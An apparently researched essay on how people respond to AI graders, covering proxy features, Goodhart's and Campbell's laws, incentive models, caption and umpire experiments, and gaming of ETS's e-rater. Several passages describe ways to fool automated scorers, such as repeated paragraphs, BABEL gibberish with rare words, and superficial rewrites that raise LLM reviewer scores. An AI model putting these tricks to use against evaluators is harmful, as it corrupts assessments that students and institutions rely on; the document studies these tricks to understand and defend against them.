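# How people adapt when an AI grades their work

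## What an AI grader measures, and why people can raise a score without better work

An AI grader is software that gives a person's work a score, rank or label with consequences for that person. The work may be an exam essay, a customer call, a job application or a company report. Some graders are small statistical models, and others are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Each is meant to measure an intended quality, such as writing ability or good service, which test designers call the construct. Because software cannot observe the construct, it computes a score from features of the text that are at best proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for it.

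People who know that a score matters to them try to raise it. Improvement raises the score by raising the quality it is meant to measure, while gaming raises the score without changing that quality. Most test preparation is probably a mixture of the two, and the grader receives only the finished work. Economists and test designers were studying this problem decades before LLMs existed, and much of what they learned applies to AI graders with little change.

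### Two ways to build a grader

The older kind of AI grader is a model trained to predict human scores. Ellis Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), described an early example, Project Essay Grade, which began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. At least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays. The team wrote programs that counted thirty things in each essay, such as commas, prepositions and average word length, and used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the teachers' judgments. The weighted counts correlated with those judgments at .71. Page coined the word "trin" for an intrinsic variable that a human judge cares about, such as aptness of word choice, and "prox" for whatever the computer counts in its place, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The programs largely ignored word order, so shuffling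 the words within each sentence would have left most of the thirty counts unchanged.

Page's team also asked English teachers to rate 256 essays on five traits, including creativity. None of the thirty counts measures creativity in any ordinary sense, yet they predicted the creativity ratings about as well as they predicted the ratings of ideas or style, and better than the ratings of organization. Page saw this as a success for the machine, and it was a success at prediction. The likely reason is that ordinary school essays that are good in one way tend to be good in others, so the number of long words can help predict originality even though long words don't make an essay original.

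Later systems use more meaningful features. The American test company Educational Testing Service has used e-rater since 1999, and Attali and Burstein (2006) describe its second version in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*. It combines error rates in grammar, usage, mechanics and style with measures of vocabulary, organization and development. The organization feature compares each essay with a minimum of five paragraphs: an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. A fourth main point adds nothing. This is closer than a comma count to what a teacher means by organization, but anyone can learn to follow the pattern. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, criticize trained graders in general because statistical fit to one group of readers usually decides the weights, and the features have no well-worked-out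 link to good writing.

The newer design gives an LLM a rubric, the written marking criteria that human examiners use. In the simplest form, which *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) calls direct holistic scoring, the model is prompted to apply the raw rubric and return one final score. Nobody chooses features, and the model may not be trained on local marks. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that proxies remain, even though the rubric names the intended quality in plain words.

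Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three LLMs (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They measured 33 surface features of each text, such as vocabulary range and sentence length, and reduced them to six components. Together with the university a text came from, these components explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' average marks, compared with 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging the three models inflates the first figure somewhat, but for single models it was between 32% and 36.5%. The component for sentence complexity and readability predicted the machine marks but had no detectable relation to the human marks. Surface features tracked machine marks more closely than human marks at Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan,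 but not clearly at Nottingham. Giving the models the full rubric did not make any of them more accurate, and it made Gemini less accurate.

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied the internal activations of 25 openly available models, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, as they scored answers to a Taiwanese English test. For each criterion in the rubric, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separated good essays from copies with that one quality spoiled. They then pushed the activations along that direction. If the grammar and vocabulary directions had separate effects, pushing along the grammar direction should help an essay with spoiled grammar much more than pushing along the vocabulary direction. The matching push helped more by only about 2% of the effect, and the same held for the seven models whose scores agreed best with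 human raters. All 25 were fairly small base models, without the further training that commercial graders usually get, so the result may not apply to those graders. Some test makers prefer not to rely on a model to keep the criteria separate. In the Duolingo English Test, as Huang and colleagues describe it, each LLM-derived rating contributes to one component of the score and can affect the total only through that component.

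### Agreement on past work

The usual evidence for a grader of either design is agreement with human marks. The standard statistic, quadratic weighted kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and it penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) reports a convention that values above .70 are acceptable for working systems and those above .80 are strong. Corsi and colleagues' best methods reached .62 at Cambridge, .42 at Nottingham and .35 at Manchester Metropolitan. So current LLMs, prompted without examples, can fall short of .70 even when no one has tried to game them.

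Even if a grader does reach .80, that figure describes work people wrote for someone other than the AI grader. The students in the British study wrote for their lecturers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools 890 agreement figures for LLM graders, all based on one shared set of ten short-answer questions that children had already answered. A high figure means that the proxies and the intended quality went together in work by writers like these. It doesn't show what happens when a writer raises a proxy without improving the quality, because hardly any of these writers had a reason to do that.

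Attali and Burstein, who built e-rater, argued that agreement with human raters on single essays is not enough to validate a grader, since a program that measures only essay length agrees with those raters almost as well as they agree with each other. They also repeated an older objection that such systems may work only for "good faith" essays. In 2006 they knew of only one published study in which people had deliberately written "bad faith" essays.

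Adaptive drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the people a model scores change their behavior in response to it. In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting with superficial edits raised the overall score that LLM reviewers gave to 36% of research papers. The experiment could not show whether human reviewers would also have preferred the edited papers, so it is unclear how much of the gain was gaming, but the score can change while the research stays the same. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers told an LLM to write for each rubric item in turn, and they note that a student with the public criteria could in principle do the same.

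### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four ways a measure fails

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law about monetary policy. In an account reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalls that central banks had adopted targets for monetary growth because past data linked monetary quantities to the rest of the economy. Some weakening of these links was to be expected in the turmoil of 1973 and 1974, but oddly, they seemed to break down worst for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said, in what he meant as a humorous, throwaway line, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The better-known version, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good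 measure".

The American social psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law by studying public programs, possibly before Goodhart. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the harder others will try to corrupt it, and the more likely its use is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law covers only the first claim, that the indicator becomes less reliable. Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured also gets worse. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific test items, which spoiled the test as evidence of learning and used up lesson time.

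"Goodhart's law" now covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four. The grading examples below do not come from that paper.

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. A college that admits the top 1% of essay scores admits some applicants whose essays the grader happened to overrate.
- Extremal: at extreme values the old relation between proxy and goal may no longer hold. Longer essays were better among those of 200 to 600 words, and now someone submits 3,000 words.
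- Causal: an intervention on the proxy leaves the goal behind, because the two were correlated for some other reason. Wide readers write well and use rare words, so a school hands out lists of rare words.
- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the measure. An applicant who knows that the grader rewards fluency submits fluent prose with no argument in it.

Regressional and extremal failures can occur without anyone reacting to the grader. If an admissions office picks from the very top of a score list, the applicants it chooses will be somewhat worse than their scores suggest, even if no applicant knows that the software exists. The size of the gap depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law* uses the simplest possible model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the harm is slight. If very large errors are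 common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, then higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality. An average agreement figure for an AI grader therefore leaves out important information about how bad the worst mistakes are and how easily a person can produce one on purpose.

Causal failures often involve no intent to cheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which being informative makes answers both longer and better, so selecting for length adds length without adding quality. A teacher who tells a class to write more may sincerely believe that longer answers are better. People who talk about gaming a grader usually mean adversarial failures. Manheim and Garrabrant include among these the case where the evaluator creates the problem by offering a reward. They call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story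 that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them, creating a source of dead cobras that had not existed when the authorities set up the scheme.

### Where the effort goes

How much damage a given score will do depends on how people divide their time. The standard model of this comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good expression in favor of the narrow skills on the test. Earlier models of incentive pay could not represent the opponents' worry because they had only one task and one measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks that draw on a single supply of attention, so a reward for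 one task pulls attention away from the others.

Their starkest result concerns a builder remodeling a house. The builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and things the owner values but cannot measure, such as courtesy and care over detail. In this example, a job done with no care is worthless, and the builder is content to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee. Under that fee, the builder is indifferent between speed and care and will split the hours as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, only time spent on speed earns extra money, so the builder spends all the hours on speed and the job is worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly.

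Translated into grading: if software scores grammar flawlessly and argument not at all, a school may do better to attach no stakes to the grammar score. Greater accuracy on grammar would not change that advice. The assumptions are strong ones, though. They require that people do some of the valuable work without a reward, and that an hour on one task is simply an hour lost to the other. Where practice at the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the advice reverses. In the version of the model with one measured and one unmeasured task, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

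B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as effort on it increases. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should shrink, possibly below zero. If a student who no longer has to think about grammar can think harder about the argument, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should grow. Which case applies to a particular grader depends on the people it grades and can't be worked out from the algebra.

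Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly ask how strong a reward should be. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which scoring rules lead people to improve and which lead them to game the score. Earlier computer-science work tended to treat every strategic response to a scoring rule as manipulation, but Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that studying for an exam is also a strategic response, and one the examiner wants. The line between improvement and gaming is not always clear. They cite Daniel Koretz, a writer on educational testing, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Proponents of testing want three of them: working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. People disagree about reallocation, alignment and coaching, and the seventh kind is cheating.

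In one model, a student chooses how to spend effort, and the evaluator sees only the results, such as marks on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 units to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 units to the homework alone. Cheating or copying raises either mark faster than study does, but the teacher can still weight the two marks so that pure study is the student's best plan. This is possible because matching the gains from one hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If cheating and copying instead add 5 units an hour, matching those gains takes 24 minutes of each, or 48 in all, which leaves the student 12 minutes to raise the marks further. Then no weights can make pure study the best plan, and neither can any more elaborate formula in which better marks never lower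 the final grade.

The general theorem has the same form. An evaluator can get people to put in a given kind of effort exactly when they cannot keep every feature at least as high with less effort of other kinds. If any reasonable scoring rule can achieve this, a weighted sum of the features can too. So when gaming an AI grader takes less effort than honest work, a more complicated formula over the same features will not fix the problem. The grader's owner needs to measure something else, preferably something that honest work affects and gaming does not. These results assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and that people respond perfectly to the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumption that people know the rule, and finds that even with full information a good rule can be hard to compute.

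In the classroom example, studying beats gaming because it raises two marks at once. The finding of Huang and colleagues is worrying if it holds for the graders now in use, because gaming could then have the same advantage. If an LLM's judgments of grammar, vocabulary and argument rise and fall together, a trick that raises one may raise all three. Nobody has shown this with real test takers.

### Ten hours of preparation

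In a simple example, a student has 10 hours to divide between x hours of learning and y hours of padding, which is anything that raises the score without improving the work. The true quality of the essay is 2√x, so the first hours of learning help more than the last. The score is 2√x + b√y, where b is how strongly padding affects the score. To get the highest score, the student divides the time so that an extra minute of either activity would add the same amount, which happens when y = (b²/4)x.

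| Grader's weakness for padding (b) | Hours learning | Hours padding | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

As b grows, the score goes up and the work gets worse. A school that watched only the average score would conclude that its students were improving.

Suppose the owner validates this grader on old essays, from a time when nobody padded. Since y is zero, the score equals the true quality for every student, whatever b is. The good grader and both bad ones all agree perfectly with true quality, so the owner could not tell them apart with any number of such essays. Real archives are a less extreme case, because some students have always padded for human markers, who have a b of their own.

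One half of Campbell's law can also hold here without the other. If every student faces the same b and responds in the same way, those with more hours to spend still write better essays and get higher scores, so the ranking stays correct. But everyone's work gets worse, by about 11% when b is 1 and 29% when b is 2. An owner who checks only the ranking would miss this decline.

The model leaves out several things. It fixes the total at 10 hours, but people may work more when a score has consequences. With b at 1, a student who puts in 12.5 hours spends 10 of them learning and is back at a quality of 6.3. The model also leaves out students who care about learning for its own sake, and the risk that someone detects and punishes padding. It treats padding as harmless to the essay, though padding probably makes an essay worse. The grader never changes, although owners of real graders revise them.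 Finally, the student knows b exactly, whereas most people have to guess and may waste hours on tricks that don't raise the score.

The most serious omission is the difference between students in what they know and what they can pay for. Suppose one student has 10 hours and doesn't know that padding works. That student spends all 10 hours on learning and scores 6.3 for work of quality 6.3. Another has only 6 hours but has bought coaching on a grader with b = 2, and splits the time evenly between learning and padding. The coached student scores 6.9 for work of quality 3.5. The ranking is now wrong too, because it places the student who paid for coaching above the one who did better work.

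## Caption writers and tennis umpires: does behavior change because the judge is an AI?

People sometimes know only whether a person or a machine will judge their work, unlike the student in the ten-hour example. To find out whether that knowledge alone changes behavior, researchers have to keep the task, the pay and the criteria fixed and vary only the judge. A few experiments do this, but field studies of working professionals mostly can't, because the AI judge usually comes with other changes.

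### Twenty captions for a person or for ChatGPT

The cleanest comparison comes from Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. In November 2024 they hired 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The researchers told 103 of them, chosen at random, that a human would grade their captions, and told the other 105 that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew that the other existed, and a line at the bottom of the screen kept reminding the writers who their judge was. Both groups had the same grading criteria, which were that a caption should be interesting, effortful and accurate.

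Participants got $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. They competed only against people with the same kind of judge, so both groups won the same share of bonuses. With a fixed pass mark, people who expected ChatGPT to grade leniently could have put in less effort. Ranking the captions avoided this because lenient grading would help a participant's rivals as much as the participant.

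Afterwards, GPT-4o, the most advanced ChatGPT model at the time, and a group of three graduate students both graded all of the roughly 4,160 captions, giving 0 to 3 points for each criterion. The researchers sent GPT-4o a separate request for each criterion because in testing it had sometimes given all three the same grade for the same reason. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with GPT-4o and $6,480 with the students, a difference that explains much of employers' interest in AI grading.

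| Average per caption | Writers expecting a human judge | Writers expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Writing time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the human graders (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for it, which one would not expect if the writers had tailored their work successfully. The human graders gave those captions higher grades, but only by a tenth of a point on a nine-point scale, and two of the three graders account for the difference. The reported p-value of .0046 also appears to come from a test that treats every caption as independent, although each writer produced twenty, so the difference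 may well be noise.

### What holding length constant can show

The paper's main finding is nonetheless that quality fell under the AI judge, but this depends on adjusting for caption length. Both kinds of grader preferred longer captions, with an extra 100 characters associated with about 1 more point from the graduate students and about half a point more from ChatGPT. Writers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote 22 more characters, which should have raised their scores by about 0.22 points with the students and 0.11 with ChatGPT. Subtracting those amounts puts their captions about 0.12 points behind with the students instead of 0.10 ahead, and increases their deficit with ChatGPT from 0.27 to about 0.38. In their full analysis, Almog and colleagues estimate the length-adjusted deficit at between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on which set of grades they use. That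 result does hold up when they account for each person having written twenty captions.

Adjusting for caption length can mislead here because the choice of judge changed the length. Adjusting for something settled before the random assignment, such as a writer's age, is harmless. But if the assignment affects length, captions of equal length in the two groups may come from different sorts of people. Suppose half of all writers are careful and write 250 characters for anyone. The other half are hasty and write 200 characters for a human but 250 for ChatGPT, adding a few true but dull details. Among captions of 250 characters, the human-judged ones all come from careful writers, while the AI-judged ones come from both sorts. The AI-judged captions therefore look worse, even though the AI judge made nobody's caption worse and led the hasty writers to write slightly more informative ones.

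The adjusted figure shows that the employer received less quality for a given number of characters, but it can't show that an AI judge makes people write worse captions. The lower quality for the length matters to a buyer who has little space or has to read everything, and much less to one who wants as much detail as possible. The unadjusted grades are the right measure of the judge's effect on overall quality, but the two kinds of grader disagree on them.

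Almog and colleagues suspect that people wrote more for ChatGPT because they expected a human to prefer something short and polished. If so, the writers were wrong, since the human graders rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did. Length is a proxy for quality, but a longer caption usually describes more of the picture, so I hesitate to call the extra 22 characters gaming.

### Pasted text and the wish to please a person

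Pasting is the study's main sign that someone used outside help, and most of it came from a few people. Of the 208 writers, 26 pasted text in at least 18 of their 20 rounds, and they account for roughly three quarters of all pasted captions. Ten extra people pasting every caption would produce about the same gap between the two groups. Because so few people could produce the gap, the doubling is less certain than the percentages make it seem.

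A second measure gave a similar result. When the researchers asked people whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 said yes. The researchers then offered people $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would label any of their own captions as ChatGPT's work, and 29 predicted that it would. Those 29 included half of the 26 heavy pasters, and such predictions were more common among people with the AI judge.

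Pasting accounts for some of the other differences. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long to write, and once the researchers separated the two kinds, the difference in writing time between the groups disappeared. The human graders gave pasted captions higher grades, which explains why they slightly preferred the AI-judged group overall. But pasting does not explain the extra length or ChatGPT's lower grades, since both appear with and without it. (Splitting the captions by pasting has the same weakness as adjusting for length, because the judge may affect who pastes.)

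People may use AI tools less when the judge is human because they care what that person thinks of them. In Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers categorized images with the help of AI recommendations. When a human-resources specialist could see how much they relied on the AI, they relied on it 14% less, from a base of 30.5%, and did the task worse as a result. This evidence is only indirect, because the specialist could see the AI use itself, while a human grader of captions sees only the text.

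The caption writers also rated how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 4.41 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. Perhaps people take more care when the approval means more to them, but this is a guess, because the experiment did not vary that feeling separately from the judge.

### Less effort for a machine

In a larger experiment, some people put in less effort when an AI evaluated their work. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 volunteers to write messages encouraging donations to a local food bank. They randomly varied whether people or an AI would evaluate the messages, and whether good ratings earned money. Among paid writers, AI evaluation cut writing time by about 23 seconds out of five and a half minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance.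 Among unpaid writers, the drop was about 7 seconds and could easily be due to chance.

The effect differed between two groups of volunteers, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. Before the task, they asked the volunteers how much priority the government should give to food shortages. Those who gave it lower priority spent 36 to 40 seconds less on their messages under AI evaluation, a fall of 12% to 14%, and paying them did not eliminate the difference. Those who gave it higher priority showed no detectable change. Effects on message quality, as judged by human raters, were small and mostly uncertain, which is not surprising because writing time only weakly predicted quality.

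Volunteers thought the AI was worse than people at picking out effective messages, and this belief accounted for about a quarter of the lost time among the less committed. Abel and colleagues tried to correct the belief by truthfully telling one group that the AI had instructions to look for messages that were sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable. Many more people in this group expected emotional language and anecdotes to score well, but they did not spend any more time writing, so knowing what an AI grader rewards does not seem to make people more willing to work for it.

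Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found in one experiment with 117 participants that students performed worse and felt they had less autonomy when a supposed AI had monitored them than when a human had. The students thought up ideas for a theme park on a video call while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched them and sent a message that they were not producing enough. They then had five minutes alone to list as many attractions for the park as they could. The feed was just an account that the researchers had set up, so the students were reacting to the belief that an AI was watching. They were also reacting to a scolding, which makes this weaker evidence about grading. The result contrasts with the caption experiment, where people produced more text for the machine, so these studies don't support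 the general claim that AI judges increase quantity.

Some of the reaction may be to fixed rules, whether or not AI applies them. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) reports an online game in which participants played workers and chose a level of performance. A manager either set a bonus threshold in advance, which a program then applied, or decided on the bonus after seeing the performance. Workers chose lower performance under the automatic rule. They rated both procedures as about equally fair and trustworthy, but they expected different thresholds. The game involved no AI judge and no real work. Still, an employer also sets up an AI grader beforehand, and the grader can't make exceptions. The caption and fundraising experiments had no group facing a simple preset rule, so they can't separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of inflexible judges.

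### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

Two of the caption researchers had already studied professionals in a setting with real stakes. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024, revised November 2026), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues studied tennis umpires before and after players could appeal to Hawk-Eye, a system that uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where a ball landed. Its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call. A stadium screen then showed the crowd the ball's path, and a wrong call was reversed.

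Hawk-Eye is closer to a measuring instrument than to an essay grader. Each call has a right answer, and the system nearly always finds it, so umpires had no proxy to exploit. They could only become more accurate or change which mistakes they made.

The researchers could compare the two periods because Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. They had 109 matches from before and 589 from after, and used challenge records and video to reconstruct the umpires' original calls. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the rate of wrong original calls was 1.1 percentage points lower after challenges were introduced, with a standard error of 0.8, so there may have been no change. The result doesn't support the worry that umpires would stop paying attention once a machine could catch their errors.

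On the closest balls, umpires' errors shifted toward calling balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. Almog and colleagues measure the shift as the change just outside the line minus the average change for balls up to 40 mm inside it, which gives 14.5 percentage points. When they use only tournaments that appear in both periods, the figure falls to 10.2 points and is no longer statistically significant. The direction of the shift is fairly consistent across their checks, but its size is uncertain.

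Their explanation lies in the rules of tennis. If an umpire wrongly lets a rally continue, the correction is simple because the ball was out and the challenger wins the point. If an umpire wrongly calls "out", play has already stopped, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can argue about that too. Umpires who dread that argument will call fewer doubtful balls out.

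Two details fit this account. Within a match, umpires adjusted more strongly after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call than after it overturned an "in" call. Challenges also corrected a larger share of wrong "in" calls (33.8%) than of wrong "out" calls (21.6%). An umpire who only wanted to be overruled less often should therefore have called more close balls out, but umpires called more of them in.

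An earlier version of this study, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), reported that umpires made fewer mistakes overall and "cared 37% more" about wrong "out" calls. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) gave the drop in mistakes as 8%. The estimate in the 2026 revision is about the same size, but the researchers now treat it as statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 37% figure no longer appears in their abstract or conclusions.

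We can't tell from this whether umpires would have reacted differently to a human reviewer. Before Hawk-Eye, players on these courts had no right to challenge the chair umpire's decisions. The right of appeal, the public replay and instant reversal all arrived with the machine. A human video referee with the same powers might have caused the same shift, especially if the awkward replay ruling is the reason for it. Clay courts did have human review, since the chair umpire could inspect the ball's mark, but the researchers left clay out, partly because their data do not show which calls changed after an inspection.

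Baseball has since provided a similar case with the same gap. In 2026, Major League Baseball let players appeal ball and strike calls to an automated system. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.1 million calls going back to 2015 and found that umpires' calls moved toward the automated strike zone by more than the earlier trend would predict. After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their next decisions near that edge of the zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. The league also redefined the zone that season, which may explain some of the movement.

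### Programmers and an AI code reviewer

On GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, a contributor proposes a change in a "pull request" and the project's maintainer decides whether to accept it. Since February 2025, maintainers have been able to use an LLM called Copilot Reviewer to comment on these requests. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who used it with 1,902 who did not, over the two years to February 2026.

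Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month after a maintainer adopted the AI reviewer, then fell, eventually below the level of the comparison group. They also got smaller, with 14.1% fewer added lines of code, 33.8% fewer changed files and 15.9% fewer commits (the saved steps that make up a request). Requests from bot accounts, most of which are simple programs that do routine updates, rose and stayed up.

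Contributors may have learned that small requests suit the new reviewer. Xu and colleagues found that maintainers accepted human requests slightly faster when the requests had an AI review, and that this advantage shrank as requests grew larger. But maintainers chose whether and when to adopt the tool, and may have done so when their projects were changing anyway. The study also could not measure how much AI the people behind human accounts were using. And it counted the requests each maintainer reviewed, so a maintainer who cleared more of a backlog with the AI's help would look the same in the data as one who received more submissions. The AI added comments, but people still made the decisions, so even a clear change in what programmers submitted would show the effect of adding an AI reviewer, not of replacing a person with one.

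## Automated essay scoring in schools and admissions tests

Testing companies have used AI graders on essays for decades, so people have had a long time to look for ways around them. Much of the published evidence concerns e-rater, the essay-scoring engine of Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS uses it in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools, and in the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language.

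### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

The second version of e-rater reduces an essay to ten numbers. Four are error rates, and a fifth measures organization against a five-paragraph model. The sixth, called development, is the average length of the essay's parts, such as a main point or a supporting idea. Two more measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same question, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6.

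Attali and Burstein explain that the engine calculates how far each feature score is from the average, takes a weighted average of these differences and rescales the result to match the scale human raters use. Organization and development generally have the largest weights, while the two measures of topic vocabulary have a combined weight of 15% on average. Because the engine adds the weighted features together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If organization had three times the weight of grammar, scoring one standard deviation above average in organization would offset scoring three below average in grammar.

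Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features independent of essay length, but length still affects them somewhat. To handle essays with no errors, the engine adds 1 to each error count before dividing by the number of words. A flawless 600-word essay therefore gets a lower error rate (1 in 600) than a flawless 200-word essay (1 in 200).

### ETS invites people to fool its engine

Attali and Burstein knew of only one study of bad-faith essays, and it came from ETS. For *Stumping e-rater®* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked 27 people, including linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists, to write GRE essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The writers had a description of e-rater's methods and the cue words it used. Two trained human readers scored the 63 essays without knowing what each writer was trying to do.

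Of the 30 essays written to get too high a score from e-rater, 26 did. E-rater scored eight of these at least two points above the human average on the six-point scale, and another twelve one to one and a half points above it. Writers found it harder to get an undeservedly low score, succeeding with 10 of 24 essays. Across all the essays, the two human readers' scores correlated at .82, but e-rater's correlated with theirs at only about .4.

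The tricks that worked best were crude. Some writers pasted in the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a few words changed and the sentences reordered. Others rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in *Stumping e-rater*, add that later versions flag such repetition and send the essay to human raters. Those flags did not catch badly reasoned essays that repeated no sentences.

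*Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, by the testing critics FairTest, describes a Virginia pupil who tried out an ETS scoring system at school. The opening paragraph of his essay repeated one sentence about wanting to see if the program worked, and the essay got a four, the highest score.

### BABEL's nonsense essays

Les Perelman, who directed writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept hearing that experts could fool automated essay graders but students could not. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into grammatical gibberish full of rare words. One BABEL essay concludes that "knowledge is vehemently and boisterously contemporary". Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that the aim was to fool the scoring engines with something less intelligent than any student.

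Perelman submitted BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scored them from 1 to 6. The engine rejected one essay as too long, at 1,071 words, and gave these scores to the other 38:

| Score | Number of essays | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 481–536 |
| 5 | 18 | 558–998 |
| 6 | 16 | 896–998 |

The average is 5.3. In ETS's figures for real GRE issue essays from 2009 and 2010, no ethnic group averaged above 4.0, whether e-rater or a person scored them.

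Extra length clearly raised the scores. Perelman made the longer essays by interleaving paragraphs from two BABEL texts on the same keywords, so the extra words were just more gibberish. But only five of the essays were under 600 words, so the table is only a rough guide to how much each extra paragraph added to the score.

In *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (2010), Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani tested a version of the scoring engine e-rater without its two measures of topic vocabulary. On GRE issue essays, its correlation with a human rater was .79, against .80 with those measures included, and ETS adopted the simpler version for the GRE. The change barely reduced agreement with human raters on essays by people who were trying to answer the question, but it removed two of the few features related to an essay's content and left separate filters to catch off-topic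 essays.

### ETS's detector and Perelman's answer

ETS responded by building a detector for BABEL essays. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which added measures of coherence and grammaticality, lowered many of the scores to a 3 on three of the five exam tasks but made little difference on the other two.

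They then trained a classifier on e-rater's feature values. It distinguished BABEL essays from student essays without error on 41,260 essays held back for testing. The task was easier than it sounds because BABEL's vocabulary scores did not overlap with the students' at all. The scoring formula had kept adding credit for rare words far beyond the level at which real students use them.

False positives were also rare. The detector flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams. (The abstract gives 76, which is the count for only one of the five tasks.) Human raters had already scored 89 of the 90 at 1 or below or marked them unscorable.

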